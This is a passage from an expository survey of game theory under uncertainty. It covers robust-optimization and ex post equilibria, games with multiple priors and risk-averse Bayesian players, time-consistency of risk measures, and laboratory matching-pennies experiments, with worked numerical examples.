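U is better than D by 1 in both columns, and R is better than L by 1 in both rows. (U,R) is therefore the only robust-optimization equilibrium, pure or mixed. The most-likely-best rule also selects this cell, but for a different reason. A cautious player 1 would still choose U against R even if the payoff of 12 at (D,R) had a 99% chance, because this player ignores how likely the payoff of 2 is.

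The worst case is more complicated when some combinations of payoffs cannot occur. Suppose player 2 plays L, and player 1 knows that either U pays 7 and D pays 1, or U pays 2 and D pays 6. U alone could pay as little as 2 and D as little as 1, but an even mixture averages 4 in both cases, so player 1 strictly prefers to randomize. As under the other rules that ignore a player's own coin toss, the mixture protects player 1 only on average, and the payoff after the toss could still be 1 or 2.

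Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, give conditions under which an equilibrium exists. Each player's strategies must form the kind of set that Kakutani's theorem requires, and the worst-case payoff must be continuous and concave in the player's own strategy. A finite game with mixed strategies and a closed, bounded uncertainty set always meets these conditions. Under the payoff table that is worst for a blend of two strategies, the blend's payoff is the weighted average of the two strategies' payoffs, and each of those is at least that strategy's own worst case. The blend's worst case is therefore at least the weighted average of the two worst cases, so the worst-case payoff is concave and Kakutani's theorem applies as before.

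### Equilibria that hold under every payoff table

An ex post equilibrium is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium under every payoff table in the uncertainty set, so no player would want to switch even after learning the true payoffs. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's own value is optimal whatever the others' values are.

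Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimization equilibrium. Write f(α, s) for a player's expected payoff from strategy s under table α, when the others play their equilibrium strategies. Let s* be the player's own equilibrium strategy and s any alternative. Because s* is a best response under every table,

f(α, s*) ≥ f(α, s) ≥ min over α′ of f(α′, s), for every α in the uncertainty set.

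The right-hand side does not depend on α, so the inequality also holds for the table that is worst for s*. The worst-case payoff of s* is therefore at least as high as that of s. The same argument works for every player.

The introduction to Crespi and colleagues' paper appears to reverse this relationship, with robust-optimization equilibrium implying ex post equilibrium. But in the running example, (U,R) is a robust-optimization equilibrium and not an ex post equilibrium, because player 1 would want to switch to D if the payoff at (D,R) turned out to be 12.

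The running example has no ex post equilibrium. Whatever mixture player 1 uses, R is better for player 2 by 1 if all the draws are low, and L is better by 4 if L's draws are high and R's are low. Player 2 therefore has no strategy that is best under every table. Robust-optimization equilibrium gives a prediction in such games, but only by assuming that players are extremely cautious.

### The cost of caution

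Crespi and colleagues make the amount of caution adjustable. They start from a game without uncertainty and a set of possible payoffs around it, then shrink the set towards the starting game by a factor δ. At δ = 0 there is no uncertainty, and at δ = 1 the players consider the whole set.

If the starting point is the mean game of the running example, each cell's worst-case payoff is (1 − δ) times its mean plus δ times its lowest payoff. This gives 4 − 2δ at (U,L), 3 at (U,R), 3 − 2δ at (D,L) and 5 − 3δ at (D,R). The pure equilibria are:

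| Level of uncertainty | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| δ below 1/2 | (U,L), (D,R) |
| δ between 1/2 and 2/3 | (D,R) |
| δ above 2/3 | (U,R) |

(U,L) disappears before (D,R), the reverse of the order under the mean-variance score. The gamble at (D,R) has a much larger variance than the one at (U,L), but its mean is higher and its worst payoff is no lower.

Crespi and colleagues define a player's opportunity cost of uncertainty as the extra payoff the player could get in the game without uncertainty by abandoning caution while the others keep their actions. At (U,R) in the mean game, player 1 gets 3 but could get 5 by switching to D, so the opportunity cost is 2. Player 2 gets 3 but could get 4 by switching to L, so the opportunity cost is 1.

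In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. A robust-optimization equilibrium is always an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, and the smallest ε for which this holds is the largest of the players' opportunity costs. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a player's opportunity cost is exactly what they could gain by switching. For (U,R), ε is 2.

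If payoffs are linear or concave in the uncertain quantities, an analyst can also calculate an upper limit on the cost without solving the robust game. The limit is δ times the largest gap, over the player's own strategies, between the payoff without uncertainty and the worst-case payoff at δ = 1. For player 1 against R, the gap is 0 for U and 3 for D, so the limit is 3δ. At δ = 2/3, where player 1 switches from D to U, the limit equals the actual cost of 2.

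Crespi and colleagues also prove a converse, that any ε-Nash equilibrium is a robust-optimization equilibrium for some uncertainty set. In their proof, each player fears a loss of up to ε from every strategy except their equilibrium strategy. Economists often explain ε-Nash equilibria by the cost of searching for a better strategy, and this result suggests ambiguity as another explanation. However, an uncertainty set chosen to fit the equilibrium explains little unless there is separate evidence that players have those fears.

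As δ falls to zero, a robust-optimization equilibrium may move smoothly to a Nash equilibrium or suddenly stop being an equilibrium, as (U,R) does at δ = 2/3 in the running example. Crespi and colleagues prove that the path is continuous if the equilibrium is unique at every level of uncertainty and each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action. Under these conditions and their general continuity assumptions, the opportunity cost also goes to zero. Finite games with mixed strategies do not satisfy strict concavity, because each player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities.

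### Two identical firms, three equilibria

Uncertainty can also create equilibria that look nothing like those of the original game. Crespi and colleagues show this with a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the prices. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns

(a − γy − bx) · x.

Here γ measures how much the rival's output lowers the firm's price, and b measures how much the firm's own output lowers it, adjusted for any change in the firm's costs.

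With a = 36, b = 0.7 and γ = 0.8, a firm's best reply to its rival's output y is (36 − 0.8y)/1.4, and in the only Nash equilibrium both firms produce about 16.4. Now suppose each firm knows only that (b, γ) lies somewhere on the line segment from (1, 0.4) to (0.4, 1.2). If a firm's own output x is more than 4/3 of y, its worst case is (1, 0.4), where its own output depresses its price strongly. If x is less than 4/3 of y, its worst case is (0.4, 1.2), where its rival's output does.

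When the rival's output is between about 11.7 and 15.9, the firm's best choice is to produce exactly 4/3 of it, because its profit is then the same in both cases. Over this range the firm produces more when its rival does, whereas without uncertainty it would produce less. The result is three equilibria:

| Outputs | Guaranteed profits | Profits if b = 0.7 and γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 18 | 129.6, 129.6 | 162, 162 |
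| 15, 20 | 90, 200 | 142.5, 200 |
| 20, 15 | 200, 90 | 200, 142.5 |

In the Nash equilibrium without uncertainty, each firm earns about 187, which is less than the larger firm earns in an unequal equilibrium. The unequal outcome is also close to an equilibrium of the original game, because if the uncertainty disappeared, the larger firm could gain only 5.7 by switching strategies and the smaller firm only 0.4.

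The unequal equilibria appear only when uncertainty is high enough, which in this example means δ above 0.6. Above that threshold, a firm cuts its output by more than one unit for each extra unit from a large rival. The paper's formula gives a threshold of 0.4 because its numerator is wrong. The unequal equilibria also require costs per unit that fall as output grows, a condition the paper does not stress. This condition follows from the model's assumption that a rival's output never lowers a firm's price by more than the firm's own output does.

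A simpler example has even more equilibria. Each of two players picks a number between 0 and 1.8, and a player who picks x against y gets (1 + α(1 − x) − y) · x. If α is 0.6, the only Nash equilibrium has both players picking about 0.73. If α could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, there are seven robust-optimization equilibria, and the players pick the same number in only one of them. A higher α raises the payoff of a player who picks less than 1 and lowers the payoff of one who picks more, so a player who maximizes the worst-case payoff picks exactly 1 against a wide range of opposing choices.

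### Sets of probability distributions

Worst-case players ignore any evidence about how likely each payoff is. In a less extreme approach, each player has a set of probability distributions and ranks actions by their lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. The lowest expected payoff is the ordinary expected payoff if the set contains one distribution, and the worst-case payoff if it contains every distribution over the possible payoffs.

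Suppose the players of the running example know the probability of each high payoff only to within a margin d, so that a probability of 0.3 could be anything from 0.3 − d to 0.3 + d. The lowest expected payoff is then 4 − 5d at (U,L) and 5 − 10d at (D,R). Both fall to 3, the certain payoff at (U,R), when d is 0.2. The pure equilibria of the mean game therefore remain equilibria for margins up to 0.2, and for larger margins the only equilibrium is (U,R).

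Kajii and Ui's *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (2004) extends this approach to games with private information. Each player starts with a set of priors, revises it after receiving a private signal, and judges each action by its lowest expected payoff over the revised set. The paper defines two equilibrium concepts. In a mixed equilibrium, players choose the best mixture of actions, and they may strictly prefer mixing because it hedges against ambiguity. An equilibrium in beliefs, adapted from Crawford, does not require players to randomize. Both kinds exist whenever the numbers of players, actions and states are finite, and both reduce to Bayes-Nash equilibrium when all players share a single prior.

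With larger sets of priors, an equilibrium may fit no single prior. In one of Kajii and Ui's examples, retold here as an investment decision, a market is in either the north or the south and is either weak or strong. A weak northern market and a weak southern market each have probability 1/4. A strong market has probability 1/2, but nobody knows how this probability divides between north and south. Player 1 sees both the region and the strength of the market, while player 2 sees only the region.

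Player 2 gets 3 from investing if player 1 invests too, 0 from investing alone, and 1 from waiting. Player 1 does better by investing in a strong market, whatever player 2 does, and by matching player 2's choice in a weak market.

In one equilibrium, player 2 never invests and player 1 invests only in strong markets. If the market is in the north, player 2 fears that all the strong markets are in the south, in which case player 1 will certainly not invest. If the market is in the south, player 2 has the opposite fear. No single prior supports both fears, because any prior gives a strong market in at least one region a probability of 1/4 or more. After learning that the market is in that region, player 2 would expect player 1 to invest at least half the time, so investing would be worth at least 1.5, compared with 1 from waiting.

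The result also depends on how player 2 revises the set of priors. Under another rule, player 2 keeps only the priors that make the observed region most likely. Player 2 would then expect player 1 to invest two times out of three, and would invest as well. In any case, the ambiguity hurts player 1, who faces no uncertainty. In another equilibrium, both players always invest and player 2 always gets 3.

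### Ambiguity and risk aversion together

Players in these models are pessimistic about which distribution is correct, but they don't mind the risk within any one distribution. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (Loizou, 2015) adds aversion to that risk. Players know only a set of distributions for the payoff table. They rank strategies by their average payoff over a stated worst share of outcomes (the average value-at-risk), using for each strategy the distribution in the set that makes this average lowest.

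Loizou shows that this model reduces to several earlier ones under suitable restrictions. If only one payoff table is possible, the equilibria are Nash equilibria. If there is one known distribution and the worst share is 100%, players maximize expected payoff. If the set of possible distributions contains every distribution over an uncertainty set, the game becomes a robust game.

Loizou's model includes Bayes-Nash equilibrium only in a limited sense, because its players have no private information. A Bayesian game with known probabilities and no private information is just the mean game. The model's main practical advantage is that an analyst can find the equilibria by solving a system of equations and inequalities in the players' probabilities. Loizou uses this method in a free-rider game and an inspection game to see how the equilibria change with each player's risk aversion.

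### When the analyst is unsure

The players may know the probabilities well even when an outside analyst does not know exactly what they believe. The analyst then wants a prediction that still holds if the model is slightly wrong, and the players need not be cautious. Kajii and Morris (1997) studied this robustness for games in which the players know the payoffs. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends it to games with incomplete information.

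In their main example, each of two players chooses α or β, and there are two equally likely states. Both players get 1 if they choose the same action in the first state or different actions in the second, and 0 otherwise. In the analyst's model, neither player learns anything about the state. Every pair of strategies therefore gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2, so every pair is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

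In a slightly changed version of the game, nature draws a number n = 0, 1, 2, …, with probability ε(1 − ε)^n for a small ε. Odd numbers give the first state and even numbers above zero give the second. At n = 0, α is player 1's better action whatever player 2 does, and player 2 wants to choose the other action. Player 1 learns only which of the groups {0}, {1,2}, {3,4} and so on contains n, and player 2 learns only which of {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and so on contains it. When n is above 1, both players still consider the two states almost equally likely.

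The reasoning goes up the numbers one step at a time, as it did for the two players whose machines exchange messages:

1. At n = 0, player 1 plays α.
2. When player 2 sees {0,1}, 0 is slightly more likely than 1, so player 2 plays β to avoid a match.
3. When player 1 sees {1,2}, 1 is slightly more likely, so player 1 plays β to match.
4. When player 2 sees {2,3}, 2 is slightly more likely, so player 2 plays α to avoid a match.

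The process continues through all the numbers and leaves a single Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which the players coordinate correctly in both states and each gets 1. In the analyst's model, the players' actions are unrelated to the state, so they coordinate correctly only half the time. No Bayes-Nash equilibrium of that model is close to the outcome in which they always coordinate correctly, so none is robust.

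Morris and Ui therefore allow the analyst to predict a kind of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator who knows the state recommends an action to each player. A player must learn nothing from the recommendation about the state or about what the other player knows, and following it must be optimal. In the example, the mediator recommends the same action to both players in the first state and different actions in the second. Each state allows two such pairs of recommendations, and the mediator chooses between them at random. Such a prediction is robust if every game close enough to the analyst's model has a similar equilibrium.

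Their main theorem gives a sufficient condition for robustness based on potential functions. A potential function changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes action. If a game has one, the set of mediated equilibria that maximize the potential's expected value is robust. If players also have a reason to raise their actions when others raise theirs, and a single Bayes-Nash equilibrium maximizes the potential, then that equilibrium is robust.

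When the players know the payoffs, a Nash equilibrium that uniquely maximizes the potential is always robust. In the mean game of the running example, the two players' payoffs are equal in each cell, so that shared payoff is itself a potential function, and its only maximum is the 5 at (D,R). An analyst who is slightly unsure of the players' beliefs should therefore predict (D,R), while players who fear the worst payoffs choose (U,R).

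This is consistent with the earlier version of the game, where player 1's secret eliminated (D,R). The secret changed player 1's expected payoff there from 5 to either 2 or 12, which is a large change in the game rather than a small error about beliefs.

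## Risk aversion with private information

When players maximize expected payoff, the equilibria are the same whether players choose complete plans before learning their types (ex ante) or choose actions after learning them (interim). When players use a risk measure instead, the equilibria may differ, because the plan that seems least risky ex ante may include an action that seems riskier than an alternative once a player knows their type. Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, call a risk measure time inconsistent if it can rank two gambles one way before some information arrives and the opposite way afterwards, whatever the information turns out to be.

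### A plan that both types want to abandon

Liu illustrates the problem with a two-player game. Each player is type G or type H and sees only their own type, and the four combinations of types are equally likely. Player 1 then chooses S or D, and player 2 chooses s or d. A plan names an action for each type, so DS means "D if G, S if H". The numbers are losses, so lower is better. Both players use AV@R at level 1/3, which leaves out the best third of outcomes and averages the rest.

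Suppose player 2 follows the plan ds. Player 1's losses are then:

| | Player 2 is G and plays d | Player 2 is H and plays s |
|---|---|---|
| Type G plays S | 52 | 28 |
| Type G plays D | 59 | 11 |
| Type H plays S | 59 | 7 |
| Type H plays D | 60 | 0 |

Before learning their type, player 1 compares complete plans. Under DS the loss is 59, 11, 59 or 7, each with probability 1/4. The worst two thirds consist of both 59s and part of the 11, so the risk is

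(1/2 × 59 + 1/6 × 11) / (2/3) = 47.

The risk is 47.4 for DD, 48.6 for SS and 49 for SD. DS is therefore player 1's best plan. The game is symmetric, so ds is also player 2's best plan against DS, and (DS, ds) is an ex ante equilibrium.

Player 1 now learns their type and applies the same rule to the two losses that are still possible. Type G has a risk of 46 from S and 47 from D. Type H has a risk of 46 from S and 45 from D. Both types want to switch, and if they do, player 1 follows SD, the worst of the four plans ex ante.

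The reversal happens because the rule leaves out different outcomes at the two stages. At the interim stage it drops the best third of each type's own outcomes, so type G gives the bad case a weight of 3/4 and the good case 1/4. Switching from D to S lowers the loss by 7 in the bad case and raises it by 17 in the good case, so at those weights it lowers the average loss. Ex ante, the rule drops the best third of all outcomes, and most of the dropped outcomes belong to type H. Type G's bad and good cases then have relative weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the switch raises the average loss. For type H, the ex ante calculation ignores the good case, so S is better, with a loss of 59 instead of 60.

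### Three equilibrium concepts

Liu defines one equilibrium concept for the ex ante stage and two for the interim stage. Each player has a coherent risk measure, a convex risk measure for which doubling every loss doubles the risk. The measure depends only on the probability distribution of the losses. As in Azrieli and Teper's model, players average over everyone's randomized choices, so only the uncertainty about types counts as risk.

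- In a risk-averse Nash equilibrium, no player can lower their ex ante risk by changing their plan.
- In a risk-averse Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no type can lower its interim risk by changing its action. Each type applies the player's original risk measure to the distribution of losses given that type.
- In a risk-revised Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no type can lower its interim risk either, but each type first adjusts how cautious it is.

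The equilibrium concepts here are the ex ante, interim and revised equilibrium. They are unrelated to the risk-averse equilibrium of Yekkehkhany and colleagues, though the names are easy to confuse.

In the example, the pure profiles (DD, ss) and (SS, dd) are equilibria both ex ante and interim. (DS, ds) is an equilibrium only ex ante, and (SD, ds) and (DS, sd) are equilibria only interim. An analyst who solved the game at the wrong stage would therefore miss some equilibria and predict other profiles that are not equilibria.

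Existence is less of a problem than agreement between ex ante and interim equilibria. Liu proves that both exist in any finite game if the risk measures are convex and never assign a lower risk to a higher loss. Quasi-convexity is enough, and the proof uses Kakutani's theorem in the same way as for quasi-concave rankings of payoffs. With continuous types and actions, Liu extends the result to pure strategies when each player's loss is convex in their own action.

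### Adjusting each type's caution

The revision uses a method that Pflug and Pichler developed for a single decision maker. It starts from a reference profile, the plans that the players expect to follow. For AV@R, the player identifies which outcomes of the reference profile fall into the worst share ex ante. Each type's own worst share is then the fraction of its outcomes that are among them.

With (DS, ds) as the reference profile, the worst two thirds contain all of type G's 59 and two thirds of its 11, which makes 5/6 of type G's outcomes. They contain type H's 59 and none of its 7, which makes half of type H's outcomes. In Liu's notation, a type's new level is

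1 − (1 − α) · Z(t),

where α is the original level and Z(t) is the weight that the ex ante calculation gives type t, divided by the type's probability. Z is 5/4 for type G and 3/4 for type H, so type G moves to level 1/6 and type H to level 1/2. (Liu's running text prints 1/6 for type H as well, but the formula gives 1/2, and Liu's final table uses that value.)

| Player 1's risk when player 2 follows ds | G plays S | G plays D | H plays S | H plays D |
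|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types at level 1/3 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 45 |
| G at level 1/6, H at level 1/2 | 42.4 | 39.8 | 59 | 60 |

Type G has become less cautious and prefers D, while type H has become more cautious and prefers S. The same holds for player 2, so (DS, ds) is a revised equilibrium.

The result depends on the reference profile. Liu also tries (DD, sd), under which player 1 loses 11, 59, 11 or 60. The two losses of 11 tie for the last place in the worst two thirds, so player 1 can count either one. If player 1 counts type H's, type G moves to level 1/2 and type H to level 1/6, and both types abandon DS again. If player 1 counts type G's instead, the levels are 1/6 and 1/2, as before, and both types keep to DS. The revision rule alone therefore does not determine how cautious each type should be.

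### From one stage to the other

Pflug and Pichler's main theorem makes the ex ante risk a weighted average of the types' revised risks:

ρ(L) = max over Z of Σ P(t) · Z(t) · ρ_Z(L | t), summed over the player's types t.

Here L is the player's random loss, ρ is the original risk measure, P(t) is the probability of type t, and ρ_Z is the measure revised according to the weights Z. In the example, the ex ante risk of DS is 1/2 × 5/4 × 39.8 + 1/2 × 3/4 × 59 = 47. When the risk measure is expected loss, every Z(t) is 1, and the formula is the ordinary average over types.

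Liu uses this formula to prove that if a profile is a revised equilibrium with itself as the reference profile, it is also an ex ante equilibrium. Suppose that no type can lower its revised risk by switching. If the weights stay at those of the reference profile, any other plan has a weighted average of revised risks at least as high as the reference profile's. The other plan's ex ante risk uses the worst weights for that plan, so it is at least as high as this average.

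The proof has a gap. Liu's definitions of the interim and revised equilibrium compare a type's strategy only with single actions, but a mixture can have a lower risk than every action in it. Suppose a player has only one type and faces two equally likely types of opponent. Action T loses nothing against the first and 10 against the second, B does the reverse, and M loses 6 against either. If the player measures risk as the average loss over the worst half of outcomes, M has a risk of 6 and T and B each have a risk of 10, so M satisfies Liu's definitions. An even mixture of T and B loses 5 on average against either opponent and has a risk of 5, so M is not an ex ante equilibrium strategy. The theorem holds if the definitions also compare the strategy with mixtures, which the existence proof already allows.

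In the other direction, Liu shows that every ex ante equilibrium is a revised equilibrium with itself as the reference if three conditions hold. Every combination of types must have positive probability, and every type must have a positive weight Z(t). The third condition, which Liu calls risk-preference revision complementarity, requires that if one strategy profile looks safer to a type than a second when the second is the reference, it still looks safer when the first is the reference.

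Two risk measures need no revision. If α is 0, players go by their expected loss, and every type stays at level 0. If α is 1, players go by their worst possible loss, and every type stays at level 1. Pflug and Pichler use counterexamples to show that these are the only two time-consistent cases when types do not adjust their weights, so any α between 0 and 1 can lead a player to change their mind.

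Worst-case players' ex ante and interim preferences can still conflict in a weaker sense. Against ds, the worst loss is 59 under both SS and DS, so DS is among the best plans ex ante. But type G prefers S, which loses at most 52, to D, which can lose 59. The ex ante calculation does not reflect this preference because the largest loss under either plan can come from type H. Type G may then have no weight ex ante, which Liu's second condition rules out. Players who learn their types before they choose should therefore solve a robust game at the interim stage.

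### Caution as a pessimistic prior

Like the convex risk measures of Mazumdar and colleagues, a coherent risk measure has a dual representation in terms of an imaginary adversary. For a coherent measure, the adversary picks the worst distribution from a fixed set. Under AV@R at level 1/3, the adversary can raise any outcome's probability to at most 3/2 times its true value. A cautious player therefore acts like a risk-neutral one who believes the worst distribution in the set.

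At (DS, ds), the worst distributions are:

| Types of players 1 and 2 | G, G | G, H | H, G | H, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Player 1's pessimistic prior | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Player 2's pessimistic prior | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

With the prior in the second row, a risk-neutral player 1 expects to lose 47 from DS and more from any other plan. If player 1 is type G, Bayes' rule gives a 60% chance that player 2 is also G, and the expected losses are 42.4 from S and 39.8 from D. Type H is certain that player 2 is G and expects to lose 59 or 60, depending on the action. These expected losses equal the revised risks. In this example, adjusting the levels is equivalent to updating a pessimistic prior by Bayes' rule, which is why the two stages agree again.

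Liu proves that every ex ante equilibrium among cautious players is also a Nash equilibrium among risk-neutral players with suitable priors of their own. When several priors are equally bad for a plan, the analyst has to pick one that makes the plan optimal, and a standard minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. For example, the even mixture of T and B loses 5 whichever opponent is more likely, but it is optimal for a risk-neutral player only if the two opponents are equally likely.

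The same argument suggests that complementarity is unnecessary, at least for AV@R. Take an ex ante equilibrium and the prior that makes a player's plan optimal. If every type has positive probability under this prior, Harsanyi's equivalence implies that the plan is also optimal for each type under its updated beliefs. A type's revised risk from the equilibrium plan equals its expected loss under those beliefs. Its revised risk from any other action is at least that action's expected loss, because revised risk is the highest expected loss over a set that includes those beliefs. So no type can lower its revised risk by switching.

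### Caution or disagreement

An analyst who observes only (DS, ds) cannot tell whether the players are cautious and agree on the probabilities or are risk-neutral and disagree about them. The difference matters because if a regulator published reliable statistics on how common each type is, risk-neutral players with mistaken priors might change their behavior, but cautious players who already knew the statistics would not.

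Observing several equilibria or several games can help distinguish a cautious player from a risk-neutral one. A risk-neutral player keeps the same prior in all of them, while a cautious player's pessimistic prior depends on which losses are largest. In the equilibrium (DD, ss), for example, player 2's pessimistic prior gives the combination (H, G) a probability of 3/8 instead of 1/4.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, reach a related conclusion in a different model. Their players do not know the distribution of types and assign a probability to each possible distribution. They take the expected payoff under each distribution, apply a concave function to it, and average the results, so the distributions under which they would do badly count for more. If all the players must share the same beliefs, but the analyst does not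 know which, this aversion to ambiguity makes more equilibria possible. If each player may have any beliefs, it does not change the set of equilibria.

Their main example shows that ambiguity aversion can have the same effect as differing beliefs. A large country wants two small ones to make peace, and can punish one of them if the talks fail. No single probability of punishment persuades both, because if one country is likely enough to be punished that it cooperates, the other is not. If the large country hides which one it would punish, two sufficiently ambiguity-averse countries may each give enough weight to being the victim that both cooperate. Two risk-neutral countries would also cooperate if each believed that it was the likely victim.

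The result depends on players being able to randomize. If players can choose only single actions, Hanany and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion adds equilibria even when beliefs are unrestricted. In the game with T, B and M, for example, no risk-neutral player chooses the compromise M, whatever the probabilities, but a very cautious player who cannot randomize does.

Liu also proves a result in the opposite direction, for risk-neutral players whose beliefs about each other's types could not all come from one common prior. Any Bayes-Nash equilibrium among these players is also an interim equilibrium among risk-averse players who share a common prior, and that prior can be any that gives every combination of types a positive probability. To prove this, Liu builds a set of distributions for each type in which the type's original belief is the worst one for the equilibrium strategies. The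 risk of any deviation is then at least its expected loss under that belief, so the type still has no reason to deviate.

This lets an analyst replace conflicting beliefs with a single lottery over types, as Harsanyi did. But Liu acknowledges that the risk measures may have no natural interpretation. The set of distributions can even contain only the type's original belief, in which case "risk aversion" is just another name for that belief. The result therefore gives a way to represent disagreement, but it isn't evidence that people who disagree are cautious.

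### What consistency costs

*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* starts from the interim stage. It gives each player one risk measure for the rivals' types and another for the player's own type. The ex ante risk of a plan is the second measure applied to the interim risks of the player's types. The ex ante and interim equilibria are then the same, apart from types with probability zero, as long as the second measure is strictly monotonic, meaning that it falls whenever some type's risk falls and no other type's rises. An ordinary average has this property, but the worst case does not.

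In Liu's game, a player who averages the interim risks at level 1/3 assigns a risk of 45.5 to SD and 46.5 to DS against ds. SD is then best at both stages, so the inconsistency disappears without any type changing its level. However, the AV@R of the player's total loss is 49, not 45.5. Liu's approach suits a firm whose board sets a limit on total risk and expects its managers to follow it. Averaging the interim risks suits players who make no decision before they know their type, and Harsanyi thought most real players were like this.

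Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, proves that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. The theorem concerns three properties:

- Dynamic consistency: a plan that is best for every type is also best ex ante.
- Consequentialism: a type considers only what can still happen, and ignores the outcomes of other types and the plans made for them.
- Common ex ante behavior: before they learn their types, all players treat uncertainty in the same way, though they may value outcomes differently. This generalizes the common prior.

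If all three properties hold and every combination of types is possible, players treat uncertainty about types as expected-utility maximizers would. Players can be cautious and still satisfy any two of the properties.

The proof is easiest to picture for players who consider the worst of several priors. Such a player is consistent only if the set of priors is rectangular, meaning it contains every combination of a possible distribution over the player's own types with possible beliefs about the others given each type. If all players share one set, it must be rectangular with respect to every player's information. Ellis shows that the set then contains only one distribution over the players' types.

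Liu's revised players give up consequentialism, which has the odd effect that a player who knows they are type G can act differently because of losses they can no longer suffer. For example, if type H lost nothing whatever happened, all of type G's outcomes would fall into the worst two thirds, so type G would compare average losses and choose D, which loses 35 on average, over S, which loses 40. If type H always lost 100, only a third of type G's outcomes would fall into the worst two thirds, and type G would choose S to avoid D's possible loss of 59. The model with separate risk measures gives up common ex ante behavior, because each player treats their own type differently from the other's.

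Hanany and colleagues also give up consequentialism. They require each player's strategy to be optimal at every point in the game, given the other players' strategies. They prove that players who satisfy this condition behave as if they revised their beliefs by a generalization of Bayes' rule that depends on the planned strategies. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game of the class they study, which includes games with several rounds.

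Other researchers keep a set of priors and look for conditions under which players follow through on their plans. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) gives an example in which such players may choose differently depending on whether they commit to a strategy in advance or decide when their turn comes. A rectangular set of priors solves the problem in that example, but an extended version shows that it does not do so in every game with several moves. Pahlke (2022) lets each player form a rectangular set from their knowledge of the game's structure. Players then behave consistently, and sequential equilibrium, a standard concept for games with several rounds, extends to them.

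Without such a remedy, cautious players may respond too little to what they learn. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) studies a receiver who gets a message through a channel of uncertain reliability and guards against the worst case. The plan that is best before the message arrives is generally no longer best afterward, and the receiver then stays closer than planned to the action that ignores the message.

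Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, gives an example in which information makes a player worse off even without an opponent. A prize is behind the left door with probability 3/5 and otherwise behind the right one. The player can bet on a door or take a lottery that wins the prize with probability just under 50%. Without further information, they bet on the left door. Before choosing, however, they hear a hint that is true if a ball drawn from an urn is yellow and false if it is black, and they know only that between 30% and 70% of the balls are yellow. If the hint is "left", the probability that the prize is behind the left door could be anything from 39% to 78%. The player judges each option by its worst case, which is 39% for the left door and 22% for the right, so they take the lottery. They also take it if the hint is "right". Either way, the hint leads the player to give up a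 60% chance of the prize for one just under 50%.

Full consistency has the opposite drawback, because it can hide a player's caution. In Ellsberg's experiment, someone who dislikes betting on either color from the unknown urn can toss a coin to pick the color and so guarantee an even chance of winning. If they follow through on the coin toss, they never need to accept a lottery with a slightly lower chance, and they behave like an expected-utility maximizer. Bade proves that this holds for a large class of decision problems and attitudes to ambiguity. As a compromise, Bade proposes players who follow through on plans that depend on real information but do not change how they rank bets because of a coin toss. These players still avoid the unknown urn but are not misled by the hint about the doors.

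Ellis cites three experiments on individual choices that resemble Ellsberg's, and all three support ways of updating that violate dynamic consistency. One of them, by Dominiak and colleagues in 2012, tested whether subjects satisfied dynamic consistency or consequentialism, and more satisfied consequentialism.

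## What people do in laboratory games

In the experiments that Ellis cites, each subject chose alone. Economists have also paid people to play against each other, mostly in games where each player has two actions and the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Such games are useful for comparing equilibrium concepts because each concept predicts how often players will choose each action. In the games below, the payoffs for each combination of actions are fixed, so a player's only risk comes from the opponent's choice. These experiments therefore do not test attitudes to payoff noise.

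### A safe action and a risky one

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, gave each player a safe action and a risky one. The payoffs are in US cents, player 1's first:

| | L (safe) | R (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| U (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| D (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In six sessions, 68 subjects kept the same role for ten rounds and faced randomly changing opponents. If both players maximized expected money, player 1 would choose U 53% of the time and player 2 would choose L 47% of the time. The subjects chose U 47% of the time and L 65% of the time, and L was the more common choice in all six sessions.

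Mistakes alone cannot explain this. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses the better action at least half the time. If player 2 chose L more than half the time, D would have the higher expected payoff for player 1, who would then choose D more than half the time. R would then be better for player 2, who would choose L less than half the time, a contradiction.

Risk aversion alone explains only half of the result. With constant relative risk aversion of r = 0.44, player 2 plays L 63% of the time in the mixed Nash equilibrium, close to what the subjects did, but player 1 plays U only 37% of the time. This is because a risk-averse player 2 is willing to play R only if player 1 plays D often.

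Goeree and colleagues combined the two explanations in one model. With r = 0.44 and a moderate rate of mistakes, it predicts both frequencies almost exactly. Beggs (2021) points out in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility* that this is not surprising, because the model has two adjustable parameters and two frequencies to fit.

A second task gives stronger evidence. The subjects also made ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid 200 or 160 cents, and a risky one, which paid 370 or 10. The probability p of the higher payoff was the same in both lotteries and rose from 0.1 to 1 over the ten choices. The experimenters then picked one choice at random and paid its result. Goeree and colleagues used these choices to estimate r = 0.31 and a rate of mistakes. An equilibrium with these two values comes close to the observed play, although the estimates used no data from the game.

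### Raising one player's prize

In a 1995 experiment by Jack Ochs, player 1 won X at (U,L) and 1 at (D,R), and player 2 won 1 in the other two cells. All other payoffs were zero. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses U half the time whatever X is, because this makes player 2 indifferent between L and R. Player 2 chooses L with probability 1/(1 + X), which is 10% when X = 9.

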